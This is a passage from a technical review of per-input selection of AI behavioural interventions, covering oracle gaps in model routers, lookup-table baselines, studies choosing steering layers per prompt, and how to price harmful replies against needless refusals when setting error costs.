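| Lindauer and colleagues, 2017 competition | Solvers | 0.38 |
| Li and colleagues | 20 small language models | 0.83 |
| Li and colleagues | 13 larger language models | 0.87 |
| Shihab and colleagues | 8 small language models | 0.86 to 0.93 |

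Solver selectors seem to come much closer to the oracle, but several differences make this a loose comparison.

The biggest difference is the measure. PAR10 counts each timeout as ten times the limit, so a selector can close much of the gap by recognizing a few cases that would time out, even if its other choices are mediocre. Accuracy weights every question equally, so a router has to be right about many questions to gain as much. An operator who penalizes serious failures heavily is using a measure closer to PAR10, and could see a remaining gap smaller than 0.83 if those failures are easy to recognize, or larger if they aren't.

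On the problems with a time limit, solver selectors could also try several solvers in turn, because a program can recognize a solution. Most of the 2017 entries used schedules that did this. The language-model routers in the table, by contrast, chose one model before seeing any answer.

The baselines also differ, because Li and colleagues picked the best single model by its accuracy on the test questions, which makes it slightly harder to beat than a model picked on training data. The competition figures are averages of the remaining gaps calculated for each collection, whereas 0.83 is one difference between average accuracies divided by another.

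Chance inflates the oracle's score in both fields, by amounts that depend on the portfolio. *The Routing Plateau* replaced single answers with majority verdicts from ten answers, and about 93% of the gap between the best router and the oracle remained. Luck in single runs therefore can't explain why routers for language models do so poorly.

Some solver collections give results much like those for language models. On industrial SAT formulas, the best remaining gaps were 0.87 and 0.59 in two 2015 collections and 0.65 in a 2017 collection. A new intervention router's gap could fall anywhere in this range, so neither field's average is a reliable forecast.

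### Three levels of possible gain

A builder can't tell from a remaining gap of 0.83 whether to look for a better training method or better features. Shihab and colleagues add a third level between the oracle gap and what a trained selector gains on new inputs. This level is what the best possible selector would gain if it saw only a given signal, such as a topic label or the prompt's text.

Let Z be the signal and let μₘ(Z) be the chance that member m succeeds given that signal. The best possible selector always picks the member with the highest μₘ(Z), so

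gain available from Z = average of maxₘ μₘ(Z) − success rate of the best fixed member

A trained selector can fall short of this, and its gain can even be negative.

In the following invented example, the signal is whether a request is about medicine or business, and there are 50 of each.

| Number of requests handled well | Medical | Business | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 40 | 25 | 65 |
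| Steering vector | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| At least one of them | 47 | 45 | 92 |

The system prompt is the best fixed intervention, with 65 successes, so the oracle gap is 27. A selector that sees only the topic does best by using the prompt for medical requests and the vector for business requests. This succeeds on 40 + 35 = 75 requests, a gain of 10. A trained selector that gets the topic wrong for a fifth of the requests, chosen at random, would succeed on about 70, a gain of 5. Better training could add at most another 5. Gaining the other 17 would require a signal that carries more information than the topic.

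For a signal with a few possible values, such as a topic label, a builder can estimate the available gain by finding the best member for each value. This doesn't work when the signal is the full text of a prompt, because almost every prompt is unique, so a trained router's gain gives only a lower limit on the available gain.

### An interval for the oracle gap

Shihab and colleagues also correct a common statistical mistake. Researchers often find the best single model on a test set and then calculate a confidence interval for the oracle gap on the same questions, as if they had chosen that model beforehand. Such an interval can be too narrow, especially when several models are nearly tied. Their alternative, for 95% confidence and K models, works like this:

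1. Calculate an exact binomial interval for the share of questions that at least one model answers correctly. Allow this interval a 2.5% chance of being wrong.
2. Do the same for each model's own accuracy, allowing each interval a chance of 2.5% ÷ K.
3. For the lower limit of the gap, subtract the highest upper limit of any model from the lower limit in step 1.
4. For the upper limit of the gap, subtract the highest lower limit of any model from the upper limit in step 1.

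The chances of error for the intervals add up to at most 5%, so all the intervals are right at once with 95% confidence. The result therefore holds whichever model is truly the best, even though the models' mistakes are correlated.

Shihab and colleagues applied this to eight models with up to seven billion parameters, using 200 questions from the mathematics test and 300 from each of the others. All figures except the last column are in percentage points.

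| Test | Oracle gap | 95% interval | Best router's gain | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (ARC-Challenge) | 9.7 | 1.6 to 18.1 | 1.4 | 14.4% |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 28.0 | 16.2 to 39.3 | 2.6 | 9.3% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.0 | 4.1 to 35.6 | 1.5 | 7.5% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 30.7 | 18.1 to 42.6 | 2.3 | 7.6% |

The intervals all lie above zero, but they are wide. For the science test, the usual method would have given an interval of 6.6 to 13.6. A builder can get a narrower interval by choosing the baseline on half of the questions and measuring the gap on the other half. In a pilot with four models and 100 to 150 questions per test, the stricter method could confirm a gap on only one of three tests, while this split confirmed a gap on all three.

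The routers gained only three to eight questions per test. A second set of intervals covers eleven policies together, eight that each always use a single model and three trained routers. The interval for the best policy's gain ran from zero to between 12 and 21 points, depending on the test, so the data are consistent with either no gain or a useful one. All eleven policies fell short of the oracle by at least 1.1 points on the science test and 17.5 on general knowledge.

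These routers were compared with the best model for each test, which is a harder baseline than the single model for everything used in LLMRouterBench. Their gains are therefore on top of what a lookup table with one model per task would achieve. Three of the four tests are multiple-choice with four options, so some of the oracle gap probably comes from weak models guessing correctly, which no feature of the question could predict.

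### How much a table by task type achieves

Lee asks how much of the gap such a table can close. Fourteen models, most of them from 2026, answered 294 questions twice at temperature zero. The questions covered seven task types, including mathematics, coding and tool use, in Korean, English and Hindi. An answer counted as correct only if it was right both times. The best single model missed 29 questions that another model got right. Assigning one model to each task type fixed 21 of the 29. Also choosing separately for each language fixed two more and left six.

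That is a remaining gap of only 8 ÷ 29, or 0.28, but Lee chose the table's entries using the same 294 questions that measured its success. With 42 questions per task type and 14 models to choose from, some models will look like specialists by luck. If all 14 were equally good, with 85% accuracy and independent mistakes, a table built this way would still appear to beat the best single model by about 15 questions. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, which makes the effect smaller, but the 21-question gain could still shrink considerably on new questions. Each task type also came from a single source, so the table may partly reflect the peculiarities of seven datasets.

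LLMRouterBench gives a less optimistic estimate. Its table by dataset, which also has the benefit of hindsight, closed only 22% of the oracle gap for the small models and 16% for the larger ones. *The Routing Plateau* likewise found large gaps within task domains. In the four domains with at least 100 questions, the best router was still 6.5 to 15.6 points below the oracle. Task type therefore doesn't generally account for most of the routing gap, despite the title of Lee's paper. The finding that a table by task achieves about as much as a trained router does seem to hold more widely.

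Re-running the same test is a second check on a router's gain. Between Lee's two runs, 221 of the 4,116 scores (5.37%) changed, although the set-up was the same. Lee treats advantages of about this size or smaller as unresolved. That is probably too strict for average accuracy, because the changes mostly cancelled out, with 115 answers going from right to wrong and 106 from wrong to right. But one leading model's total rose from 249 to 252 correct answers, so a router that wins by two or three questions may not have gained anything. The baseline was also unstable, with five different models coming first across ten ways of scoring or dividing the questions.

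### The table as a required baseline

A router that beats the best fixed intervention may have learned nothing beyond which type of request it is looking at. Every evaluation of an intervention router should therefore include a lookup table as a baseline:

1. Choose a short list of request types, such as medical questions, coding, fiction and signs of distress, before looking at the scores.
2. On the training data, average the cost of every intervention within each type, and assign the type the intervention with the lowest average. Use the default for types with too few examples.
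3. Test the table on the same held-out families as the router, with the labels that a classifier infers and not the true ones.
4. Report the best fixed intervention, the table, the router and the oracle together, and give a confidence interval for the difference between the router and the table.

In LLMRouterBench, Avengers beat the best single model by 3.9 points but fell 1.2 points short of the hindsight table. A table built from training data would be a fairer comparison and would score a little lower, so Avengers might well tie with it.

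If the router doesn't clearly beat the table, the operator should deploy the table. A person can read every entry, see why a request got a particular intervention, and change one entry without retraining anything. A table with few types also has less room to overfit. But it treats all requests of one type alike, so it can't separate a parent's question about a safe dose from a question about a fatal one. A router that reliably makes such distinctions has a real advantage, but it may barely change the average, so the operator may have to check the matched pairs and the inputs where mistakes do the most harm.

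## Experiments that choose steering layers for each input

A lookup table does about as well as many routers that choose between language models. Two studies from 2026 allow a similar comparison for interventions on a single model. Both choose which of the model's layers receives a steering vector, and both test every layer on every input, so they can calculate how well an oracle would do.

The choice of layer affects safety as well as effectiveness. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) warn in *TopoSteer* that steering at a poorly chosen layer can be worse than not steering.

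### How much the best layer varies

Gadgil and colleagues tested 13 behaviours, including narcissism, belief in utilitarianism and willingness to accept a new goal. Each behaviour has 1,000 multiple-choice questions, with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite. The team steered one layer at a time in Llama 2 (7 billion parameters, 32 layers) and Qwen 1.5 (14 billion parameters, 40 layers).

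They measured how far the vector shifted the model's preference between the two answers. For each question, they calculated

m(α) = log p(target answer) − log p(opposite answer)

at seven strengths α from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line is the question's steerability. A slope of 1.5 means that each extra unit of strength multiplies the odds of the target answer by e^1.5, or about 4.5. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model the wrong way.

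For each behaviour, the baseline was the single layer with the highest average steerability. Choosing the best layer separately for every question raised steerability by 55% on Llama and 86% on Qwen. The best layer was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed one on Llama and 6.5 away on Qwen. For a typical behaviour, 24 of Llama's 32 layers were the best choice for at least one training question, as were 35 of Qwen's 40.

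The team read these probabilities directly from the model, so randomness in sampling words doesn't inflate the oracle's score here. Quirks in how a question is worded still could, because the same question is used both to choose the layer and to score it.

Gadgil and colleagues also built a toy model to show why the best layer can differ between inputs. The model has four possible inputs and two layers where steering can be applied. Its second layer replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes part of the steering applied at the first layer for some inputs but not for others. Two inputs are best steered at the first layer and two at the second, and steering any of them at the other layer makes the behaviour worse than no steering.

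### Predicting the layer from the prompt

Gadgil and colleagues trained a small neural network for each behaviour to predict the best layer from a text embedding of the prompt. They used 40% of the questions for training, 10% for validation and 50% for testing.

They tried the predictor with two kinds of vector. The standard kind, the averaged difference that Panickssery and colleagues introduced, is the same for every prompt. The other, called Learn to Steer, uses a second small network to produce a different vector for each prompt. The table gives average steerability. The last two rows come from an extra test on a newer model with 64 layers.

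| Model | Vector | Fixed layer | Predicted layer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | Standard | 1.259 | 1.502 | 19% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Learn to Steer | 2.098 | 2.363 | 13% |
| Qwen 1.5 (14B) | Standard | 1.493 | 1.675 | 12% |
| Qwen 1.5 (14B) | Learn to Steer | 1.888 | 2.071 | 10% |
| Qwen3 (32B) | Standard | 0.229 | 0.985 | 330% |
| Qwen3 (32B) | Learn to Steer | 0.873 | 0.982 | 12% |

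The predictor helped in every row, but by much less than the oracle. With standard vectors, it gained 19% on Llama, compared with the oracle's 55%, and 12% on Qwen 1.5, compared with the oracle's 86%. These figures suggest remaining gaps of roughly 0.65 and 0.86 of the oracle's gain, although the percentages may not be exactly the same kind of average.

The large gain on Qwen3 mostly reflects a weak baseline. With a fixed layer, the standard vector steered in the intended direction on only 52% of questions. Changing only the vector raised steerability from 0.229 to 0.873, most of the gain the predictor achieved. On the two older models, the better vector at a fixed layer beat the standard vector at a predicted layer. It therefore makes sense to try improving the intervention before adding a selector.

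Selection also reduced the number of questions on which steering failed or backfired. With standard vectors, the share of questions with a positive slope rose from 75% to 85% on Llama and from 83% to 85% on Qwen 1.5.

The predictor could be useful without finding the best layer for every question. When Gadgil and colleagues steered every question at its second-best or third-best layer, average steerability was still above the fixed-layer baseline, and it fell below only with the fourth-best. They therefore simplified the training labels by taking each question's two or three best layers and labeling the question with whichever was most often the best across the dataset. On Qwen 1.5 with standard vectors, this raised steerability from 1.675 to about 1.75.

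### Shifted prompts and safety data

Gadgil and colleagues tested the predictor, without retraining it, on prompts unlike its training data. They added a sentence to each prompt asserting or denying the behaviour, such as a statement that the model subscribes to a certain moral philosophy. The sentence went in the system prompt or the user's message. With standard vectors, the predicted layers improved on the fixed layer by 12% to 47% across the two older models. In a few cases, the average slope was negative with the fixed layer but positive with the predicted layers.

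This is encouraging, but an added sentence is a mild change. The questions still came from the same 13 sets, and each behaviour had its own predictor, so the test is closer to a reworded version of a familiar attack than to a new family of attacks.

The team also used two datasets with full-length answers, TruthfulQA and a sample of 1,000 questions from PKU-SafeRLHF. PKU-SafeRLHF pairs safer and less safe replies to risky requests. The predictors picked the best layer for about 45% of the TruthfulQA questions and 40% of the PKU-SafeRLHF questions.

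On the safety data, standard vectors at a fixed layer had a steerability of −0.045 on Llama, which is effectively zero. Using predicted layers raised it to 0.857, but the share of questions with a positive slope rose only from 48% to 56%, so steering towards safety still failed or backfired on the other 44%. On Qwen 1.5, the share rose from 67% to 69%.

These scores compare the probabilities of two replies that people or models had already written, so they don't show whether the steered model's own replies are safe. A judge model rated generated replies for fluency, repetition and coherence and found almost no difference from unsteered ones, but it didn't rate their safety.

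### Searching 4,960 sets of layers

Steering several layers at once makes the choice harder, because a 32-layer model has 4,960 possible sets of three layers. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) tried all 4,960 sets on every test input.

The experiments used the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, and six traits from a public set of yes/no questions. The traits include conscientiousness, belief in Christianity and a desire to have the greatest possible impact on the world. For conscientiousness, the answer that matches the trait is "yes" to a statement about the importance of being tidy and "no" to one about being irresponsible. Each trait had 700 statements for making the steering vectors, 200 for training the selector and choosing the fixed sets, and 100 for testing.

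The score is the lift, the percentage-point rise in the probability of the trait-consistent answer. A high lift isn't always desirable, because an operator would want to suppress some of these traits. In one example, Aya had almost no probability, before steering, of agreeing that it should promote technologies that increase its own influence. Steering a fixed set of layers raised the probability to 3%, while steering layers chosen for that statement raised it to 91%. A more precise selector therefore also makes harmful steering more effective.

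The model already gave the trait-consistent answer a probability of at least 99% on many test inputs, so steering could barely improve them. The main comparisons exclude these inputs and use the remaining 350 for Llama and 120 for Aya.

The search showed that many layers are interchangeable. In the middle of both models, the steering vectors at different layers point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.65 on Llama and 0.61 on Aya, where 1 means identical directions. For every trait, the three layers with the largest individual effects came within 2.6 points of the best set, averaged over all test inputs. In a third of Llama's best sets and 61% of Aya's, one of the three layers had almost no effect, so the other two would have done nearly as well.

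### The ranker, the classifier and the gate

The full search needs to know the trait-consistent answer, so it can't run on live traffic. Nelwan and Wicaksono's deployable method works as follows:

1. Convert the prompt to an embedding and compress it to 25 numbers.
2. Feed these to a small neural network, the ranker, which gives each of the 32 layers a score. Its training target is the effect of steering each layer alone on the 200 training statements.
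3. Feed the same 25 numbers to a separate classifier that predicts whether "yes" or "no" is the trait-consistent answer.
4. Steer the top-ranked layer, then the top two, and so on up to a maximum of five, measuring the lift towards the predicted answer each time. Stop when another layer adds almost nothing, and keep the number of layers with the highest lift.

The last step is a gate that determines how many layers to steer, extending gates that only determine whether to steer. It selected an average of 2.6 layers for Llama and 1.8 for Aya, and kept nearly all the improvement from always steering three. On Llama, the whole selection took 76 milliseconds per prompt, so a 200-token reply took 2.3% longer than with a fixed set of layers.

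With three layers at full strength, the ranker achieved 93% of the full search's lift on Llama and 66% on Aya. Nelwan and Wicaksono then tested all 135 traits in the collection, and the ranker beat a fixed set of layers on at least 122 of them for each model. But the fixed set, which came from an existing layer-selection method called LayerNavigator, was an easy baseline to beat, since its average lift on Aya's six main traits was only 0.6 points.

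### Why two fixed sets did as well

Nelwan and Wicaksono also built a much simpler selector, a lookup table with two rows. On the training data, they found the best set of three layers for statements whose trait-consistent answer is "yes" and the best set for those whose answer is "no". For a new prompt, the classifier predicts the answer and the selector uses the matching set.

The table matched or beat the ranker in most comparisons. With three layers, the ranker did better in 4 of 12 combinations of trait and steering strength on Llama and in none of 12 on Aya. When both methods used the gate, the table did at least as well in 19 of 24 combinations.

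This is probably because one fixed set of layers has opposite effects on the two groups. On Llama, the three layers with the best average individual effects raised the probability of the trait-consistent answer by about 10 to 19 points when that answer was "yes", but lowered it when the answer was "no". The vector may partly encode the word "yes", although Nelwan and Wicaksono say their data don't establish this. Either way, knowing whether the trait-consistent answer is "yes" or "no" is enough to avoid the worst mismatches.

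Nelwan and Wicaksono also tested how much is left to gain within each group by steering each input with the best layers for a different input that had the same trait-consistent answer. Averaged over the six traits, the lift fell from 32.5 to 29.0 points on Llama and from 21.7 to 14.9 on Aya. On one Llama trait, the lift was 30 points when using layers from an input with the same answer and 13 when using layers from one with the opposite answer.

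They report that the loss from borrowing is statistically significant for every trait and conclude that inputs differ in which layers suit them. The significance test adds little, because an input's own best set is by definition the highest-scoring of all 4,960, so no borrowed set could have beaten it. The size of the loss is more informative, but some of it may come from how the statement happened to be worded. Scoring each set on a reworded version of the statement would help show how much.

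Finding the two-row table's layer sets by exhaustive search took 992,000 runs of the model for each combination, compared with 6,400 to train the ranker. A version of the table that used the three best individual layers for each answer also took 6,400 runs. It still beat the ranker in all 12 comparisons on Aya but lost 8 of 12 on Llama.

The ranker adds some benefit on Llama when the budget is fixed, but most of the benefit came from one fact about the input. Gadgil and colleagues didn't test a selector that uses only that fact, so some of their predictor's gain may also come from recognizing which answer fits the behaviour.

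### The study rescored by remaining gap

The ranker's 93% and 66% are shares of the lift over no steering. A builder deciding whether to train a selector needs to know how much it improves on the best fixed set of layers. Nelwan and Wicaksono don't report this improvement as a share of the oracle gap, so the calculation here is new. It uses the average lifts they publish for three layers at full strength and weights the six traits equally.

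On Llama, the best fixed set chosen on training data has an average lift of 25.40 points, the ranker 30.32 and the full search 32.53. The share of the gap that the ranker closes is therefore

(30.32 − 25.40) ÷ (32.53 − 25.40) = 4.92 ÷ 7.13 = 69%

On Aya, the ranker does slightly worse than the fixed set:

(15.32 − 15.87) ÷ (21.70 − 15.87) = −0.55 ÷ 5.83 = −9%

The two-row table closes most of the gap on Aya:

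(20.78 − 15.87) ÷ (21.70 − 15.87) = 4.91 ÷ 5.83 = 84%

Subtracting each share from 1 gives the remaining gap.

| How the three layers are chosen | Llama: lift | Llama: remaining gap | Aya: lift | Aya: remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed set from training data | 25.40 | 1 | 15.87 | 1 |
| Ranker | 30.32 | 0.31 | 15.32 | 1.09 |
| Two fixed sets, chosen by predicted answer | 30.10 | 0.34 | 20.78 | 0.16 |
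| Largest individual effects, using the true answer | 31.37 | 0.16 | 18.33 | 0.58 |
| Full search (oracle) | 32.53 | 0 | 21.70 | 0 |

The figures differ so much from the original 93% and 66% because the fixed set already achieves most of the oracle's lift (78% on Llama and 73% on Aya). A selector no better than the fixed set would still appear to recover about three quarters of the lift.

The fourth row shows how the ranker would perform if it learned its training target perfectly. On Aya, it would still leave 0.58 of the gap open, much more than the two-row table leaves. The ranker's target ignores how layers combine, while the table's sets came from a search over whole sets. Before collecting more training data, a builder can check in the same way whether perfect predictions would be good enough.

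The Aya figures rest on only 8 to 32 inputs per trait, and one trait, conscientiousness, has a large influence. On that trait, the fixed set gained 39.2 points and the ranker 26.6. Excluding it lowers the ranker's remaining gap on Aya from 1.09 to 0.73 but barely changes the table's, from 0.16 to 0.13. Averaging over both steering strengths in the study instead gives 0.93 for the ranker and 0.17 for the table. The table's advantage on Aya is therefore fairly robust, but it is unclear whether the ranker beats a fixed set there.

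On Llama, the table's weak point was the desire to create allies, where it gained 32.6 points, compared with 40.0 for the single fixed set. The classifier was also worst at telling the two answers apart on this trait.

The remaining gaps of 0.16 and 0.34 are lower than the averages for the best solver selectors and much lower than those for routers between language models. However, this setting was unusually easy because the classifier predicted the trait-consistent answer correctly about 97% of the time, and that answer was a strong indicator of which layers would work. An operator can't expect a single yes/no property to be as informative in ordinary conversations.

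### New kinds of statement

Nelwan and Wicaksono also trained the ranker on five traits and tested it on the sixth, a kind of held-out test that selectors often fail. Averaged over both steering strengths, the ranker's lift on Llama was 23.6 points, compared with 26.4 when they trained it on the trait being tested. On Aya, the lift fell from 13.8 points to 6.6, and it was negative on one trait.

The best fixed sets for these traits, chosen with each trait's own training data, averaged 22.6 points on Llama and 13.4 on Aya. On a new trait, the ranker did about as well as a tuned fixed set on one model and half as well on the other. This was only a partial test of generalization to new traits, because every trait kept its own steering vectors. A different prompt template would require retraining both the ranker and the classifier.

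### Corrupted answers and collapsed text

Steering can also reverse answers that were already trait-consistent. Nelwan and Wicaksono counted these reversals over 2,400 evaluations (1,200 test inputs, each at two steering strengths). The fixed set here consists of the layers with the best average individual effects.

| Layers steered | Fixed set: answers corrected | Fixed set: answers corrupted | Chosen per input: corrected | Chosen per input: corrupted |
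|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 12 | 146 | 0 |
| 2 | 201 | 35 | 203 | 0 |
| 3 | 223 | 96 | 228 | 0 |
| 4 | 227 | 189 | 232 | 0 |
| 5 | 228 | 249 | 233 | 0 |

With a fixed set of layers, steering five layers instead of three corrected only five more answers and corrupted 153 more. At five layers, steering did more harm than good. Most of the lost probability was on inputs where the model had been nearly certain of the right answer, and the main comparisons leave those inputs out. An evaluation restricted to inputs with room for improvement can therefore miss most of the damage.

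The per-input columns use the true answers to pick the layers, so no deployed selector could match them reliably. The gated ranker corrupted about one answer in a hundred in its worst case. The study doesn't report how many answers the two-row table corrupted, so it's unclear whether the table is as safe as the ranker.

One way to limit such damage is to penalize it while tuning. *Steer2Adapt* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a handful of examples to search for a mixture of existing steering vectors that suits a task. The search rewards corrected answers but gives a much larger penalty for turning a right answer wrong. On a test of refusals with Qwen 2.5, a standard vector lowered the score from 80.5 to 61.3, while the mixture raised it to 88.5. Every input in a task gets the same mixture, so the method improves a fixed intervention rather than choosing one for each input.

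Too much steering can also make a model's text collapse into repetition. Nelwan and Wicaksono asked the steered models to explain their answers and measured the perplexity of the explanations, which is how poorly another language model predicts the text. They counted a rise of more than 100 points as a severe failure. Of 942 severe failures, 915 came from steering Llama at full strength towards a desire to create allies. Of those 915, 30 occurred with three steered layers, 261 with four and 624 with five.

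For that trait, the gate reduced the ranker's severe failures from five to two, but it also lowered the average lift from 15.9 points to 10.6. On Llama's other five traits at full strength, the gate didn't improve fluency. Weaker steering also prevented the large failures but reduced the lift somewhat. Steering at the same layers made Llama's text collapse but left Aya's largely unaffected, so settings that are safe for one model may not be safe for another.

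In 206 test cases, the model strongly favoured the answer that didn't fit the trait, and in 155 of them (75%) no method changed the answer, including the full search. Choosing better among these layers can't help with those 155 cases, but a different strength or a different kind of intervention might. This is a reason to include more than steering vectors in a portfolio.

### When the answer and the explanation disagree

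A model can give the trait-consistent answer and then explain that it holds no such view. Nelwan and Wicaksono used a judge model to check how often the answer and the explanation together endorsed the trait.

| Method | Llama | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 47.5% | 34.4% |
| LayerNavigator's fixed set | 65.0% | 41.0% |
| Fixed set with the best average individual effects | 62.6% | 48.6% |
| Ranker | 64.0% | 44.9% |
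| Full search | 58.4% | 34.6% |

Per-input selection has no clear advantage on this measure. The ranker and the two fixed sets scored too similarly to distinguish on either model. The full search, which is the oracle for yes/no answers, did worse than the ranker on both models, and on Aya it did no better than not steering at all. One probable reason is that when the answer was already certain, the full search often picked layers with almost no effect, so the explanation stayed the same.

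No human checked the judge's verdicts, and the researchers hadn't planned the comparison in advance. Still, the comparison shows that the oracle choice under one score can be a poor choice under another. An operator who cares about what a model writes needs to score the writing itself when estimating the oracle gap.

### From choosing layers to choosing interventions

The two studies are the most direct evidence on selecting behavioural interventions per input, but their scope is narrow. The models have 7 to 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current systems. Most of the inputs are yes/no or multiple-choice questions, and each selector needs labelled examples of the target behaviour. Neither study tests whether steering one behaviour changes another, such as whether reducing narcissism also weakens refusals.

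More importantly, every member of these portfolios is a steering vector. Different layers tend to be substitutes, so the results are weak evidence of how well a selector would choose among a system prompt, a vector, a filter and a hand-over. Those interventions may complement one another more, but their mistakes may also be more serious.

Newer methods adapt other parts of the intervention to each input. *IDEEA* (2026) selects the steering direction. It groups activations into clusters, pairs clusters that show the behaviour with clusters that don't, and derives one direction from each pair. In one version, a new input gets the direction of its nearest cluster, just as clustering methods for solver selection choose a solver by nearest cluster.

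*HiRoute* (2026) selects among prompts. A router estimates the probability that a request is safe. If that probability is above a threshold, the model answers with no added prompt. Otherwise, the system combines a general safety prompt with one built from the request's scores on specific risks. Raising the threshold applies these safety prompts to more requests, which generally makes replies safer but can make them less useful.

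*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) comes closer to choosing between different kinds of intervention. It is a trained guard that decides, before each action an AI agent takes, whether to execute the action, ask a person or refuse. The operator can adjust the boundary between executing and asking, but the rule for refusing is fixed. However, none of these three options changes how the model generates its reply.

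No one appears to have yet published an experiment that scores prompts, vectors, filters and hand-overs on the same inputs and then trains a selector to choose among them.

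## Setting error costs when a wrong choice can cause harm

Anyone building a router that chooses among interventions has to decide how much each kind of mistake counts, because an average that treats all mistakes alike can rank a dangerous policy above a safer one.

Suppose an operator receives 10,000 requests, 1% of them harmful, and has two interventions. The light one doesn't affect ordinary users, but the model still gives a harmful reply to every harmful request. The strict one prevents every harmful reply but makes answers to harmless requests worse. A detector flags 95% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. The router applies the strict intervention to flagged requests and the light one to the rest.

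Always using the light intervention is the right choice on 9,900 inputs, or 99%. The router chooses correctly on 95 harmful inputs and 9,405 harmless ones, or 95% of all inputs. An operator who judged by accuracy alone would switch the router off, even though the router lets through 5 harmful replies instead of 100.

### How solver researchers priced a timeout

Solver researchers faced a milder version of this problem, because a timeout is worse than the lost running time alone. They addressed it with PAR10, which counts a timeout as ten times the time limit, though the factor of ten is only a convention. In *On the Evaluation of (Meta-)solver Approaches*, Amadini, Gabbrielli and colleagues (2023) define a general measure, PARλ, which counts a timeout as λ times the limit, and note that the SAT competitions use λ = 2.

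The choice of λ can decide which selector wins. In this invented example, the limit is 1,000 seconds:

| Selector | Problems solved | Average time when solved | PAR1 | PAR2 | PAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 90% | 50 s | 145 s | 245 s | 1,045 s |
| Careful | 95% | 200 s | 240 s | 290 s | 690 s |

The quick selector wins if λ is below 2.9 and the careful one wins if it is higher.

Amadini and colleagues found such reversals in results from 15 collections of problems. When they compared selectors by how close each came to the oracle's PAR10, ASAP, whose second version won the 2017 competition, ranked first. With PAR1, it ranked third. Under another competition's scoring rule, which awards points for beating rivals on each problem, ASAP fell from first to last and a random forest classifier rose from last to first. The classifier was faster on 11,983 problems, many of them easy, and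 ASAP on only 3,618, but ASAP solved more problems overall. Counting wins between alignment interventions could likewise favor one that does better on many easy inputs but fails on more inputs overall.

### When to choose the light intervention

To set the penalty for a language model, let C be the cost of a harmful reply and r the cost of needless strictness, such as refusing a harmless request. Let p be the probability that an input will lead to harm under the light intervention. The expected cost of the light intervention is pC. The strict one costs r if the input was harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)r. The light intervention is cheaper when pC < (1 − p)r, which rearranges to

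p < r ÷ (r + C)

With r = 1 and C = 100, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1%. The operator should therefore use the strict intervention on an input that is 98% likely to be harmless.

In the example, each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as C, so the router's 495 false alarms and 5 misses give a total error cost of 495 + 5C.

| Cost of a harmful reply (C) | Threshold for p | Always light | Always strict | Router |
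|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 200 | 9,900 | 505 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 10,000 | 9,900 | 995 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 100,000 | 9,900 | 5,495 |
| 1,881 | 0.053% | 188,100 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| 5,000 | 0.020% | 500,000 | 9,900 | 25,495 |

At C = 100, the router's error cost is about a tenth of either fixed policy's. Compared with always using the strict intervention, the router spares 9,405 harmless inputs and lets through 5 harmful replies, or 1,881 inputs spared for each harmful reply. Always using the strict intervention is therefore better when C is above 1,881. The switching rule gives the same threshold. Of the 9,410 inputs that the detector clears, 5 (0.053%) are harmful, and that risk is too high for the light intervention when C is above 1,881.

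An operator in that position can first try making the detector more sensitive. If a lower threshold catches 99% of harmful requests but flags 30% of harmless ones, the router's error cost becomes 2,970 + C. This is lower than the error cost of the original setting when C is above about 619, and lower than that of constant strictness when C is below 6,930.

The formula assumes that the strict intervention always works. If it lowers the probability of a harmful reply from 100% to 20%, wrongly choosing the light intervention adds only 0.8C. The strict intervention can also cause serious harm, for instance when a model refuses to tell a parent what to do about an overdose. r is larger for such questions, so the threshold should be higher. If C is 1,000, raising r from 1 to 10 moves the threshold from 0.1% to about 1%.

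C depends on how bad the operator thinks a harmful reply is, so no experiment can determine what it should be. Publishing the costs for a range of C values, as in the table, is more useful than publishing one total, because readers who disagree about C can see whether their disagreement would change the decision.

### Choosing under uncertainty about the cost

A selector that predicts only the average result can overlook a small chance of disaster. Suppose that, with a limit of 1,000 seconds, solver A takes 100 seconds on 95% of formulas like the current one and would need 2,000 on the rest, while solver B always takes 300. A's expected running time is lower, at 195 seconds, but its expected PAR10 is 595, compared with 300 for B.

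*Run2Survive* (Tornede, Wever and colleagues, 2020) addressed this by predicting the whole range of possible running times for each solver. It used survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. A run that timed out is similar, because it shows only that the solver needed longer than the limit. Discarding those runs, which make up as much as 73.5% of the data in a collection, would make solvers look faster than they are.

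They then tried three ways of choosing a solver on 26 collections. The first minimized expected running time, and the second minimized expected PAR10. The third used a penalty that rises steeply with running time, with its shape tuned on the training data. The PAR10 version did better than the first on 10 collections and worse on 9, while the tuned version did better than the first on 11 and worse on 7. The tuned version also beat the best fixed solver on all but one collection.

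So caution helped somewhat, but not in every case, and training directly on PAR10 wasn't clearly best even though PAR10 was the final measure. One reason is that a heavy penalty near the time limit magnifies any error in the estimated risk of a timeout. The builder of an intervention router can likewise train with several penalties, as long as they select among the resulting routers on held-out data using the operator's C.

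### When the grader makes mistakes

Large values of C magnify mistakes by the judge that scores the replies. Suppose the judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful. At C = 100, this adds an average of 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the measured cost of the light intervention on harmless inputs. Strictness also has a cost of 1 on those inputs, so the light intervention appears to have no advantage. Checking the judge's verdicts by hand therefore matters more as C rises.

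The definition of failure matters too. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions. The strictest counts only harmful replies, the next adds failures to refuse, and the broadest also adds gibberish. GPT-OSS, one of the models tested, produced gibberish in 6.10% of its replies. Gemma produced almost none, but 14.14% of its replies counted as failures to refuse. If all three kinds of failure have the same cost C, a router could choose an intervention just to prevent gibberish, so it makes more sense to give each kind its own cost.

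### Failures too rare to count

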